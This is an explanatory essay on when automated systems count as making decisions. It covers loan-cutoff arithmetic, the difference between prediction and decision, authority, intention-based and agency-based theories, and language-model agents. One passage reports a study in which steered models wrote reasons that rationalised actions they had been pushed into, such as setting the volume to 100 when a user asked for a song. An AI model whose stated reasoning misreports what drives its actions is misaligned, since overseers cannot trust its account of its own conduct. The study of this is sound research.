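# Delegating decisions to automated systems: what counts as a machine making a decision

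## The parts of a decision and three questions about machines

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to settle, or help settle, questions that people would otherwise settle case by case. Banks use them to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applications, and public bodies to work out who qualifies for housing assistance or unemployment benefit. An everyday example is a spam filter, which removes messages from an inbox without anyone checking each one.

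People often say that an algorithm decided to refuse a loan, fire a driver or choose a target. In the case of the loan, this may mean that a computer produced a number which a bank employee read and acted on, or that the computer sent out the refusal with no employee involved. The bank may have authorised the computer to do so, or it may have given the final say to an employee who in practice never disagrees with the computer. Whether the algorithm decided in any of these situations depends on what a decision consists of.

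### One loan application

A bank receives a loan application. A statistical model that the bank fitted to its records of past borrowers estimates the applicant's probability of default (failure to repay) at 12%. A repaid loan earns the bank 1,000, a default costs it 6,000, and a refusal earns and costs nothing.

Write *p* for the probability of default. Over many loans of this kind, a share 1 − *p* earns 1,000 apiece and a share *p* loses 6,000 apiece. Lending therefore pays, on average, when

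(1 − *p*) × 1,000 > *p* × 6,000.

Adding *p* × 1,000 to both sides gives 1,000 > *p* × 7,000, so the bank should lend when *p* is below 1/7, or about 14.3%. The applicant's 12% is below this cutoff, so the bank grants the loan, with a small average gain of 160 (880 minus 720).

Now suppose the bank recovers less from borrowers who stop paying, so that each default costs 9,000. The cutoff falls to 1,000/10,000, or 10%. The applicant has the same history and the model still produces 12%, but the bank refuses because lending would now lose 200 on average.

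With a gain *G* from repayment and a loss *L* from default, the cutoff is *G*/(*G* + *L*). *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) states an equivalent rule for any choice between acting and holding back, based on the loss from acting wrongly and the loss from wrongly holding back. Pauker and Kassirer had derived such a cutoff for medical treatment in 1975. According to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), people who pick cutoffs have generally not based them on that result. A cutoff of one half is reasonable if the two mistakes are equally harmful and the model is correctly specified. But in the loan case, it would have the bank lend to someone with a 45% chance of default, at an average loss of 2,150.

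The costs of the two errors can also differ between applicants. The credit-approval exercise in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives each customer a separate cutoff based on those costs, so two people with the same 12% estimate can get different decisions.

The decision also depends on what the bank could do instead of lending. A refusal has so far been worth nothing, but a bank that refuses still has the money. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) write in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* that "the prediction alone does not solve the decision problem". Their version of the loan problem includes the profit that the bank could make by investing the sum in another line of business. If that profit is 200, the bank does better to refuse the 12% applicant, since lending brings in only 160, even though the prediction and the cost of a default are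 unchanged. The bank may also impose a requirement such as equal acceptance rates for two groups of applicants, which can change the rule again.

Sometimes the prediction hardly affects the decision. If a default cost the bank only 50, the cutoff would be above 95% and nearly everyone would get a loan. *From Prediction to Decision* (2026), which tests methods for training models on costly financial events, describes a similar case. Given the costs specified for a loan-default task, the best action was to intervene in almost every case. The paper left the task out of its main results because a simple cutoff already captured most of the available value and further training could add almost nothing.

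A prediction does not determine a decision until someone supplies the options and puts a value on each result. If one of the values is missing, there is no cutoff. Yamin and colleagues built test cases of this kind. In one, a student has passed none of her first-year courses and a college must choose whether to offer support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the college should step in when the probability of dropping out is above about 9%. The researchers then replaced the cost of unnecessary support with a remark that the support takes about 45 minutes. The correct response to this version is to report a probability, name the missing cost and make no choice.

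The prediction still matters. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) explains that the cutoff rule is well understood when the predicted risk is calibrated, meaning that of the applicants assigned a 12% risk, 12 in 100 actually default. If 16 in 100 of them default, the bank loses an average of 120 per loan, even though it calculated a profit.

### The parts of the loan decision

The loan case contains several things that everyday talk lumps together as "the decision".

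| Term | Meaning | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision problem | A choice among options whose results depend on facts not fully known, with a value attached to each result | Lend or refuse, when the applicant may repay (1,000) or default (−6,000) and a refusal is worth 0 |
| Prediction | An estimate of an unknown fact | The 12% probability of default |
| Decision rule | A mapping from information to options, fixed before the case arrives | Lend if *p* is below 14.3%, otherwise refuse |
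| Recommendation | An output that names an option but leaves its adoption to someone else | The word "approve" on a loan officer's screen |
| Execution | Carrying out the option | The transfer of the money, or the refusal letter |
| Data-driven system | A system whose decision rule or predictions are fitted to data instead of written out by a person | The default model |

A prediction in this sense can be about the present as well as the future. For example, a model can estimate whether a patient has a certain disease today. Scantamburlo and colleagues point out that predictions and decisions are also judged by different standards. We can check predicted default rates against what borrowers later did, but no such record can show whether a decision was accurate, so we can judge it only by its purpose and consequences.

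Only the predictions in the bank's arrangement are data-driven. They come from past loans, while a person worked out the cutoff from the bank's accounts. Other arrangements derive the whole rule from data. In the 1980s a British medical school fitted a program to its old admissions files to reproduce the selection. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) recounts in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the human selectors had. Anyone who objects to the bank's figure of 6,000 can find it and argue about it, whereas the school's program took on its selectors' preferences from the files.

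In European law, the line between artificial intelligence and other software differs slightly from the line between fitted and written rules. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude programs that only execute rules written by people, but they include expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that human specialists have encoded and are not fitted to data.

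Execution is easy to overlook because it usually follows a decision at once. Scantamburlo and colleagues recount that medieval philosophers distinguished between taking advice, resolving what to do, and carrying it out. A bank can approve a loan but, through a clerk's oversight, never pay it. It can also pay out by mistake on an application that nobody approved. An outsider would naturally speak of "the decision to lend" in the second case, although nobody made that decision. In *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (2018), the computer scientist Bergstra warns against inferring a decision from an action that would normally require one.

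A machine that estimates a risk well may still choose an action that doesn't follow from its estimate. Yamin and colleagues told six small language models (programs that produce text) the penalties involved and asked them to report a probability and select an action in the same response. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning and before further training, between a quarter and a half of each model's choices contradicted the action its stated probability implied. Further training considerably reduced the error. These results concern small models, and Yamin and colleagues describe the largest ones as imperfect but fairly coherent.

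### What people call a decision

Writers on algorithms use the word "decision" for different parts of this sequence. Zuiderveen Borgesius uses it for any output, finding or outcome of a computational procedure, both in his report for the Council of Europe and in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2020). On this definition, the 12% is already a decision, even before anyone considers whether to lend.

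The broad usage suits both works because they are about discrimination, where many of the risks are similar whether a computer refuses the applicant or a bank employee does so after reading the computer's assessment. Employees may follow the computer because it seems infallible or because doing so reduces their own responsibility. But the fact that the model produced an output explains little about what settled the application, since it would have produced one whether or not anybody used it.

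The European Commission uses "decision" more narrowly. Its guidelines list predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as separate kinds of output, and they reserve "decision" for a fully automated process that produces an outcome without human intervention. A recommendation becomes a decision if the organisation applies it automatically. In the loan example, a program that displays "approve" on an officer's screen has made a recommendation. If the bank removes the officer and connects the program to the payment system, the same word from the same code counts as a decision. Only the bank's procedure has changed, so we cannot use a definition of this kind to learn what the program itself is able to do.

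Theories of decision taking set more conditions. Bergstra defines a decision as an event in which an agent, acting in a role that carries some power, produces a lasting statement for others to put into effect. The agent must also have an expectation of what will follow. Bergstra treats the decision, the statement and the statement's effects as separate things. He classes any selection from a predetermined menu as a choice, not a decision.

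The exclusion is hard to apply to the loan. Lending and refusing are the two options on a menu, so a program that selects between them would only be choosing, and so would a loan officer. Yet one of Bergstra's own examples of a decision is giving or refusing permission to someone who has asked for it, which is close to what a bank does with an application. His shorthand definition, that to decide is to promote a proposed outcome to the status of an actual one, suggests a way to resolve this. The model and the cutoff would choose "approve", and the decision would be whatever act makes "approve" binding on the bank. The theory allows a machine to perform that act, and Bergstra expects software to take the decider's role where decisions must come faster than people can manage.

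Depending on the definition, the decision about the same loan occurs when the system produces the 12% figure, when the bank applies the output without review, or when an approval becomes binding. Using one definition everywhere would make the terminology neater, but it would not resolve most disputes about machines, because people who disagree over whether an algorithm refused a loan are often talking about different things.

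### Capacity, real authority and formal authority

They may be disagreeing about whether the system can decide at all. This is the question of capacity, or what a thing must have to be able to make decisions and whether a default model with a cutoff has it. Candidates include intentions, preferences among options, and an understanding of reasons. Someone who thinks deciding requires an intention may accept every fact about how the bank's software works and still deny that the software decided anything.

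A different question is whether the system's output settled the outcome. If the bank pays out whenever *p* is below 14.3%, with no further check, the output settles each application, given the rule. If an officer reads the 12% together with the applicant's payslips and quite often refuses, the output does not settle the outcome. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, regardless of who holds the right to that control. The term comes from economics, where a formal model explains how someone other than the person nominally in charge can gain such control. Controlling single applications does not mean controlling the cutoff. Whoever entered 6,000 instead of 9,000 moved it for every applicant without looking at any of them.

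The last question is whether anyone gave the system the right to settle the outcome. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide. Someone who holds it delegates when they let another person or a system settle a class of cases. A bank might delegate decisions on all loans below a certain size to its software and keep the rest for its officers. If a fault then lets the software approve a larger loan, and the money goes out, the software has settled a case it had no right to settle. Statutes on automated decisions use their own tests, which do not exactly match any of the three questions.

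The answers can differ within a single case, as an example from Bergstra that involves no machine shows. A committee picks one of the available candidates for a post, and a higher body receives the committee's advice and makes the appointment. Suppose the higher body has always appointed the committee's candidate and never opens the files. The committee's members are able to decide things, and their pick settles who gets the job, but they have no right to appoint anyone.

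If a program that ranks the candidates replaces the committee, and the higher body signs as before, the program's ranking settles who gets the job. The program has no more right to appoint than the committee had. Only its capacity to decide is newly in doubt. The signing record is evidence about real authority, and the appointment rules establish who holds formal authority, but neither helps show whether the program has that capacity.

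## Deciding as forming an intention

Whether a loan model or a ranking program can decide depends on what deciding is. Philosophers of action, who study the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them, mostly regard deciding as a mental act. On their dominant account, a person who decides forms an intention in a single moment. *Deciding* (Mele 2003) is the main statement of this view.

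### How people come to have intentions

An intention is a settled commitment to do something. A loan officer can go on wanting both to help an applicant and to avoid a bad debt. Once she intends to refuse, she stops weighing the alternatives unless something reopens the matter. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) credits this point to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people filter later options through the commitments they have already made. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, philosophers of action now widely think that intentions cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs.

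Deciding also differs from deliberating. The officer may spend twenty minutes on the file, but she decides when she settles on refusing. Mele (2011), in *Free Will and Science*, calls such a decision an act of "executive assent to a first-person plan of action". Along the way she may also decide that something is true, for instance that the payslips are genuine, but this leaves open what to do about the loan. The default model's 12% is an answer to a factual question of this sort.

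People also acquire many intentions without deciding anything. Mele's example is a man, Al, who unlocks his office door every morning. He intends to unlock it, but nothing calls for a decision. If he heard a fight inside, he might stop to consider whether to unlock the door or walk away, and might then decide to unlock it. Mele believes that uncertainty about what to do helps prompt every practical decision, so people don't make such decisions without it.

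Some decisions are about actions well in the future. A credit manager might decide in January that, starting in February, the bank will refuse every applicant whose risk is above 14.3%. She has then formed an intention about applications that nobody has written yet.

### What guides a decision

If deciding is an action, the person who decides should have some control over what she decides. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, shows why it is hard to say where this control comes from. In an ordinary intentional action, an intention guides what the person does. When the basketball player Magic Johnson drove to the basket intending to shoot a hook shot, he knew what he was trying to do and what would count as success. But a few seconds earlier, when he had an open shot and decided not to take it, he had no such intention to guide his decision. Before a decision, people typically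 intend only to decide what to do. If Johnson had already intended to decide against shooting, he would have had nothing left to decide.

An officer deciding on an application can't just consult her preferences and pick the top one. Shepherd points to a model by Franz Dietrich and Christian List in which a person's reasons fix her preferences and her preferences fix her choice. In that model, deliberation can change which reasons move her. If the officer pictures the applicant's family losing their home, her preferences may have shifted by the time she finishes thinking. A wish to do whatever is best doesn't help her either, because she still has to work out which option is best.

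Hugh McCann answers that a decision needs no earlier intention to guide it. When someone decides, she intends to decide exactly as she does, and this intention is part of the act itself. Shepherd objects that if nothing earlier explains why she formed this intention and not another, it remains unclear how she controlled which one she formed.

Other philosophers conclude that decisions are not actions. Galen Strawson describes most of them as a kind of rational reflex that people experience as action. On his view, a person can set her mind to a problem and bring it back when it wanders, but the conclusion then comes to her. Wayne Wu is open to a similar view, on which people control their deliberation and the decision follows automatically at its end. If either view is right, a machine's result can't be ruled out as a decision just because it follows automatically from the machine's processing,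 since human decisions follow automatically too.

Shepherd compares deliberation with skilled movement to try to save the idea that decisions are actions. A woman dancing at a concert swivels her hips intentionally, though she had not planned to. Her general intention to dance draws on movements she has learned, and her attention to the music and the other dancers helps determine which movement comes next. Someone who deliberates likewise has a stock of practised mental operations, such as imagining, comparing and hypothesising. Forming an intention is another of these operations, and a deliberator can perform it as soon as she recognises that it is time to stop deliberating.

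What the loan officer decides comes from what she is attending to when she decides. Suppose she has been comparing the applicant's income with his rent, and she notices that the rent takes up most of his income. She attends to refusing, and to the rent as a reason to refuse, and recognises that she has enough grounds to decide. Her general intention to decide what to do then produces an intention to refuse.

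The solution explains how a decision can have definite content when the intention behind it had none. Its weaker part is the claim that the last step is an action. Shepherd supports the comparison with experiments in which people learn to control their brain activity by seeing or hearing a live signal of it. These experiments are evidence that people control mental operations in much the way they control movements, but they did not test the forming of intentions. Wu could agree that attention supplies the content and still call the last step automatic. Shepherd replies that anyone who accepts that imagining and comparing can be actions needs a special reason to treat forming an intention differently.

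### The argument from intention

The dominant account suggests a short argument that machines do not decide.

1. Deciding requires forming an intention out of felt unsettledness about what to do.
2. Present automated systems have no intentions and feel no unsettledness.
3. So present automated systems do not decide.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The argument does not depend on machines being inaccurate or unfair, so it applies equally to a loan model with a perfect record and one with a poor record. It is also separate from the complaint that machines calculate where people use judgement.

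In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) makes a similar argument about the large language models behind chatbots. His subject is moral responsibility, which he thinks requires an agent that can bear commitments. He holds that a language model only maps inputs to probable outputs, that any meaning its text seems to have is derived rather than intrinsic, and that the model does not own its outputs as commitments.

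### Does deciding require felt unsettledness?

The first premise excludes much of what people ordinarily call deciding. Suppose a bank officer approves two hundred straightforward applications in a week without hesitating over any. The bank's records show two hundred decisions, but on Mele's account she may have made none, since she was no more uncertain than Al was at his door. A defender of the premise can accept this, but must also accept that, because she was making no decisions, a bank that replaces her with software has handed none to a machine.

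Very fast decisions cause less trouble. Shepherd accepts that acquiring an intention without any deliberation is not an intentional action, but he adds that deliberation can be very brief. Someone faced with two equally good options may notice that they are equal, be uncertain for an instant, and then see that it doesn't matter which she takes. Mele (2013), in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, suggests that an automatic process breaks the tie in many such cases. The unsettledness can evidently be so brief that a person would have trouble reporting it afterwards.

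The unsettledness probably does not have to be felt, either. In experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, people flexed a wrist whenever they wished. On average, a brain signal began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, while people dated their first awareness of an urge or decision to about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain had decided before the person knew. Mele disputes this because the early signal may be a cause of a later decision rather than the decision itself. But he accepts that people have unconscious intentions, such as an experienced driver's intention to signal before a turn. He also allows that someone might settle a question unconsciously a fraction of a second before it seems to her that she settles it.

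The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further, claiming that humans never consciously decide to act. Shepherd, in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, argues that Carruthers fails to establish this. But even if Carruthers were right, it would be more natural to conclude that people can settle a question without feeling it become settled than that they never decide anything. Anyone who holds that deciding requires felt uncertainty beforehand would then have to explain why the uncertainty must be felt when the settling need not be.

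Philosophers also disagree about what has to come before a decision. Suppose Al decides at 11:59 to toss a coin at noon and doesn't reopen the question. Could he still decide at noon to keep holding the coin? Mele has used a case like this to argue against the thesis that every decision is intentional partly because of an earlier intention. His opponents reply that the case is impossible, because Al cannot actively form a new intention unless he is first unsettled about what to do. They accept that his intention to toss the coin might give way to an intention to keep holding it, as happens when people simply find that they have changed their minds, but they don't count this as a decision.

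If the opponents are right, deciding requires first being unsettled, but the intention that precedes the decision can be modest. A toddler with no concept of a decision can still decide what to eat, because an intention to eat either the apple or the banana can lead to a decision between them. So a machine would not need to understand what deciding is, but it would need a goal that it could reach in more than one way, and it would need to be in a state of not having settled on one of them. That state must involve more than a lack of certainty, since a stone also lacks certainty.

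Collective decisions are the hardest case for the premise that deciding requires feeling unsettled. Suppose a committee votes four to three to recommend a candidate, and each of the seven members was sure how to vote before the meeting began. The committee had not settled the matter until it voted, yet no member felt uncertain, and the committee has no feelings apart from theirs. Either the committee did not decide, or a group can decide without feeling unsettled. Someone who thinks it did not decide can treat "the committee decided" as shorthand for seven votes and a counting rule.

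The law's willingness to assign intentions to companies doesn't resolve this. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that in contract, tort, corporate and criminal law, intent has never been simply a report of inner mental states. To allocate blame and manage risk, courts infer intent, impute it and sometimes treat a fiction as fact. A court could do the same for software without learning anything about what goes on inside it.

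The premise is therefore most defensible in a weaker form, in which deciding requires only forming an intention about a previously unsettled matter. Anyone who thinks deciding also requires the feeling has to deny that committees decide and explain what the feeling contributes.

### Could a machine have intentions?

Much of Shepherd's account describes what a mind does without specifying what it must be made of. He takes two properties from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp that any system needs in order to deliberate. Systematicity is the ability to represent particular things and recombine them into new thoughts. A system that can represent a red car and a blue house should also be able to represent a blue car. Stimulus-independence is the ability to represent things without being prompted by the current surroundings. An animal that could think only about what it was perceiving would have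 little use for systematicity.

A system could have both properties and still not deliberate. Shepherd imagines one whose thoughts are triggered at random and combine by random association, so that it is capable only of involuntary mind-wandering. Deliberation must also have a goal, and the deliberator must look for an option that satisfies the relevant constraints, including ones not currently in mind. In Shepherd's example, Dave stands in front of the milk, wanting both to enjoy his cereal and to lose weight, but has forgotten that he promised his wife to stop buying whole milk. The promise is a real constraint on his choice, so his deliberation is defective if he never recalls it.

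Nothing in this list is obviously beyond a machine, and researchers have long designed software around intentions. In a belief-desire-intention design, which draws on Bratman's work, a program records its goals and the plans it has adopted. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines intention for artificial agents in this tradition. Its definition includes commitment but does not model states of mind. Ward gives a formal definition based on a system's reasons for choosing an action, and uses it to infer the intentions of language models from their behaviour.

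Whether such states are really intentions depends on a general dispute about minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, instrumentalists think it is appropriate to attribute mental states to something when this helps to predict its behaviour. Most defenders of the standard theory of action are realists, who also require the right internal states with the right content. If a chess program reliably behaves as if it wants your queen, that may satisfy an instrumentalist, but a realist would want to examine its internal states. Keshet's requirement of intrinsic content is stricter still, and a system could not meet it just by planning well.

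In *Iwan Williams*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams suggests that intentions may be a cluster of features which a system can have to differing degrees. It might then be more informative to ask which of these features a particular system has than whether it has intentions.

### The loan scorer

The bank's default model has almost none of them. It receives the same fields for every applicant and returns a number. It cannot consider an applicant whose data it has not been given or recall a forgotten promise, and it has no goal to pursue by one route or another. The cutoff adds a comparison of that number with 14.3%.

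The model's 12% risk of default expresses uncertainty about what the applicant will do, whereas the uncertainty Mele describes is about what to do oneself. A human officer might hesitate over an applicant at 14.2%, which is close to the cutoff, but the program approves him exactly as it approves an applicant at 2%. So the second premise is true of the loan scorer however one reads the first, and on the intention account the scorer does not decide. The credit manager who adopted the cutoff may have decided about applications in general, but quite possibly nobody decided about this one.

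### A planning agent built on a language model

Suppose the bank uses a different program for borrowers who have fallen behind. It reads their files, drafts a repayment plan for each, writes to them, and changes the plan when they reply. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the general design of such language agents. A language model is part of a larger program that stores memories and uses the model to draw conclusions from them and make plans. In Smallville, a simulated town, each agent forms a detailed plan for the day and revises it as needed.

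This program meets much of Shepherd's description. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models have robust internal representations of the world. One of their examples is a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Simple classifiers could predict from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The program's stored notes also give it some stimulus-independence, since it can return to a borrower's file when no new letter has arrived. A repayment plan that rules out some of its later options works rather like an intention in Bratman's sense.

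How firmly the agent holds to its plans remains uncertain. Goldstein and Levinstein think the behaviour of language models in games suggests the rich planning that beliefs and desires require, but they do not consider the data decisive. They still consider it an open question whether the models have stable dispositions to act. An agent that drops its plan whenever someone rephrases a message has little commitment to it, even if the plan is written down.

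Several experiments offer evidence on whether such a system is ever undecided. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two small models that write out their reasoning before choosing whether to call a tool, such as a search function. A simple classifier could predict each model's choice from its internal activity before the model had written a word, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier's prediction at the start of the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

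The researchers then altered the internal activity to push the models towards calling a tool. At the strongest setting, this changed the action in 21% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, while a push in an unrelated direction changed none. The written reasoning often rationalized the change. One model had a function for setting the volume but none for playing music, so when a user asked for a song, it normally explained that it couldn't play one. After the push, it generated a rationale for setting the volume to 100 and did so.

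The system may only have been leaning towards an option in advance, although it looks as if it had already decided and its written deliberation was partly for show. Mele makes this point about similar brain research. In one experiment, scientists used brain scans to predict with about 60% accuracy which of two buttons people would press, several seconds before they pressed it. Mele thinks the scans more likely detected a slight bias towards one button than a decision to press it. The signal in the language models is considerably stronger, but a system can lean strongly towards an option without having decided, and in some cases the reading at the end differed from the one at the start.

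*Why2Speak* (2026) found a different pattern in a model that chooses whether to intervene or abstain. For most of the model's reasoning, its internal activity predicted the eventual choice little better than the text alone did, but it became much more predictive at the end. When the model had to answer without reasoning, its internal activity revealed the choice from the start. So, at least when it reasons, the model seems to begin without a settled choice and then form one.

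The signal these classifiers detect could easily be mistaken for a commitment. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested a classifier on a reasoning model answering multiple-choice questions, just before the model first mentioned an option it would later reject. The classifier identified that option 79% of the time and the model's final answer only 30% of the time, so it was apparently detecting what the model would write next. Because one of the experiment's controls failed, the paper presents this result as a description, not as evidence about reasoning models in general.

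Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods of looking inside language models are too fragile to establish whether the models have intentions, and that such work must be grounded in behaviour. For the repayment agent, one could check whether it keeps to a plan when a borrower sends an irrelevant complaint and reconsiders when he reports losing his job. If it reliably did both, an instrumentalist would have good reason to say that it forms intentions and sometimes decides. A realist would still ask whether the right internal states produced the behaviour. Someone who thinks deciding requires feeling unsettled would not be persuaded, because the agent could pass every test like this without feeling anything.

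## Deciding as choosing between options

A rival to the intention-forming account holds that a system makes a decision if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent choosing among alternatives. We can explain people's decisions in the same way. When a loan officer turns down an applicant, a colleague can explain why by citing what she knew about the applicant, what she wanted to avoid and what else she could have done, without knowing what went through her mind at that moment.

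### The intentional stance

The test goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of making sense of a system. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) illustrates them with everyday cases. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics and the system's starting conditions. For a thermostat, this means following the current through the circuit. The design stance is quicker, because an observer who knows that a thermostat is meant to keep a room at a set temperature can predict when the heating will come on.

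If neither is enough, the observer can take the intentional stance, which means attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to the system and using them to predict what it will do. Suppose Krisztina likes Handel and the opera house puts on his *Orlando*. Her friends can predict that she will buy a ticket without knowing anything about the state of her brain.

Dennett holds that a system counts as an agent if the intentional stance is an appropriate way to understand it. He does not think this makes agency a matter of taste. He imagines a Martian scientist who can calculate everything from physics, and argues that the Martian would still miss "real patterns". In Krisztina's case, the Martian could predict each movement of her body but would not see that her visits to the box office are connected to Handel.

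### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, turns this idea into a list of conditions. He uses "free will" to mean the ordinary ability to choose and control a course of action, which a judge assumes in someone who signs a contract but not in a sleepwalker. His conditions for free will can therefore also serve as an account of deciding.

The first condition is intentional agency, the ability to act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. List defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a target state or a ranking of possible states. Neither definition involves feelings, and he thinks something could have free will without being conscious.

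The system must also have alternative possibilities, meaning that there is sometimes more than one thing it could do.

Finally, it must have causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does. List gives the example of raising his arm in a committee to vote yes. He would not have raised it if he had not intended to vote yes, and he would still have raised it in similar circumstances if he had the same intention. His intention explains the movement better than an exact description of his neurons does, because his arm would still have gone up if a few neurons had fired differently.

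This view accounts for committees more easily than the view that deciding requires feeling unsettled. List counts suitably organised groups as agents, and a committee can meet his conditions whatever its members felt. One of his reasons for counting groups is that economists and other social scientists routinely explain what firms do by their goals and options.

### Alternatives in a deterministic program

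Many programs are deterministic, so the exact state of the computer fixes what happens next. It is hard to see how such a program could have alternatives. List argues that what is possible depends on how finely one describes the system.

Take the language-model agent that writes to borrowers who have fallen behind. Suppose the computer could be in either of two states, *s*₁ and *s*₂, which differ only in the number that the program uses to vary its choice of words. In both states, the program has the same goal of getting the debt repaid, and its records show the same debt and the news that the borrower has lost his job. From *s*₁ the program offers a payment holiday, and from *s*₂ it offers smaller instalments. An engineer who knows the full state can tell which offer will follow, but both offers are possible given only the program's information and goal, because these are the same in *s*₁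 and *s*₂.

List concludes that a system can be deterministic at the level of its circuits and still have alternatives at the level of agency. He thinks only the level of agency matters for choice. A system can also be predictable at that level and still have alternatives. For example, List's friends know that he never orders alcohol in restaurants, but he still chooses his drink.

However, almost any system has alternatives if it is described coarsely enough. A low barometer reading is compatible with both rain and a dry afternoon, but that doesn't mean the sky chooses between them. List avoids this result by counting only alternatives at a level where the system is best understood as an agent. He also argues that explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals assumes that the agent has options, evaluates them and picks one. A system that meets the first condition therefore meets the second almost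 automatically, and most of the disagreement is about whether the system is best explained as an agent.

### Four systems

It is easy to describe quite different systems as agents.

| System | "Belief" | "Goal" | Options | What would change the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The room is at 17°C | A room at 20°C | Heating on or off | A different reading or setting |
| Chess program | The position on the board | A high score on its measure of good positions | Every legal move | A different position or measure |
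| Loan scorer with cutoff | The applicant's risk is 12% | To lend only below 14.3% | Approve or refuse | A different estimate or cutoff |
| Repayment agent | The borrower has lost his job | Repayment of the debt | Write, wait, look something up, offer a new plan | Different news or a different instruction |

If filling in a row were enough, all four systems would count as making decisions. List therefore adds that we should attribute free will to a system only if treating it as an agent explains its behaviour better than not doing so.

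The thermostat clearly fails. "The heating comes on below 20°C" predicts everything it does, and talk of what the thermostat believes adds nothing.

The loan scorer fails almost as clearly. "It approves applicants whose estimated risk is below 14.3%" predicts every outcome once the estimate is known. The cutoff reflects the bank's goal of avoiding losses, and if the bank lowered it to 10% because defaults became more expensive, anyone explaining the change would mention that goal. But that explanation treats the bank as the agent and doesn't require the scorer to want anything.

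List thinks that the chess program fails too, because it can be described as a fixed rule that takes each position on the board to the next, without saying that it looks for the best move. This verdict is less secure because chess has far too many positions for anyone to write the rule out, so a usable version has to mention the program's measure of good positions. List concedes in a footnote that a description relying on this measure may not eliminate choice. A human opponent would also benefit from asking what the program is trying to achieve.

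The evidence is mixed on whether the repayment agent has beliefs. List takes seriously the worry that language models give inconsistent answers when people reword a question, which suggests they lack stable beliefs. But he also cites Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that training might produce belief-like internal states because they could help a model predict text. He adds Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that language models had internal representations of places and times that held up when the researchers varied the wording.

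The evidence on control is also mixed. In the tool-calling experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues, something inside the models evidently affected what they did, but their written reasons did not always affect it. The repayment agent probably meets List's conditions if it reliably changes its offers when a borrower's circumstances change, and not for irrelevant reasons. It can meet them even if it does nothing until a letter arrives. List compares systems that wait for prompts to hibernating animals, whose agency is inactive for part of the time.

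### Martela's claim about generative agents

In a 2025 paper, the philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela makes the stronger claim that agents built on language models already have "functional free will". He means that we cannot understand or predict their behaviour without assuming that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he does not claim that they are conscious or that their intentions alter physical chains of cause and effect.

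Martela examined Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone he devised with the cognitive abilities of present-day drones. He believes that his conclusion applies broadly to current agents of this type, although, according to The Debrief, he acknowledges that he looked only at these two.

The drone illustrates what follows from the three conditions, but Martela invented its behaviour, so it is not evidence that any actual drone meets them. Voyager is a better case because it exists. But Martela says that the agent explanation is the only viable one, which is hard to establish for a program built from separate parts. An engineer who knows what each part is for can explain much of the program's behaviour from the design stance, such as why it sets itself a new task after finishing the last. Martela would have to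 show that the engineer's explanation cannot account for Voyager's behaviour, which is more likely for some of that behaviour than for all of it.

### Whether the test is too easy to pass

People attribute agency freely. Wong cites a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel in which viewers attributed agency to geometric shapes moving in two dimensions. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier wants researchers to reserve the word "agent" for systems that things can be "up to".

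List replies with the comparison he applies to the thermostat. An agent explanation must be better than the alternatives, and being available or feeling natural is not enough. But he has changed his mind about how strong this requirement should be. In a draft from late 2024, he required the agent explanation to be "explanatorily indispensable". By March 2025 he required only that it be "explanatorily superior", and in the abstract of the August 2025 version he asks for "good explanatory reasons".

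Under the stricter standard, the chess program might not count as an agent. Anyone with enough time could work through its calculations without mentioning goals, so the agent explanation is not strictly indispensable, though it may still be superior for predicting what the program will do next. The standard could also exclude too much, because a complete physical explanation might in principle be available even for a human being. List avoids this by asking what is feasible in practice. He would count a system as an agent if it is so complex that we cannot practically explain it any other way.

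But what is feasible depends on who is explaining. Suppose researchers become so much better at reading the internal activity of language models that they can predict the repayment agent's letters without mentioning its goals. It would be strange if the agent therefore stopped making decisions, since nothing about it would have changed.

Dennett's Martian suggests a way to make the test less dependent on the observer. Even an observer who could do without the agent explanation would miss a real pattern by dropping it, so whether the agent decides does not depend on our skills. But by the same reasoning the chess program also passes the test, and List wants to exclude it. "It gives up a pawn whenever this wins a piece" describes a pattern that a record of positions and moves would hide. The thermostat fails with or without Dennett's defence, because the simple rule leaves out no pattern in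 its behaviour.

### Whether a useful description is a true one

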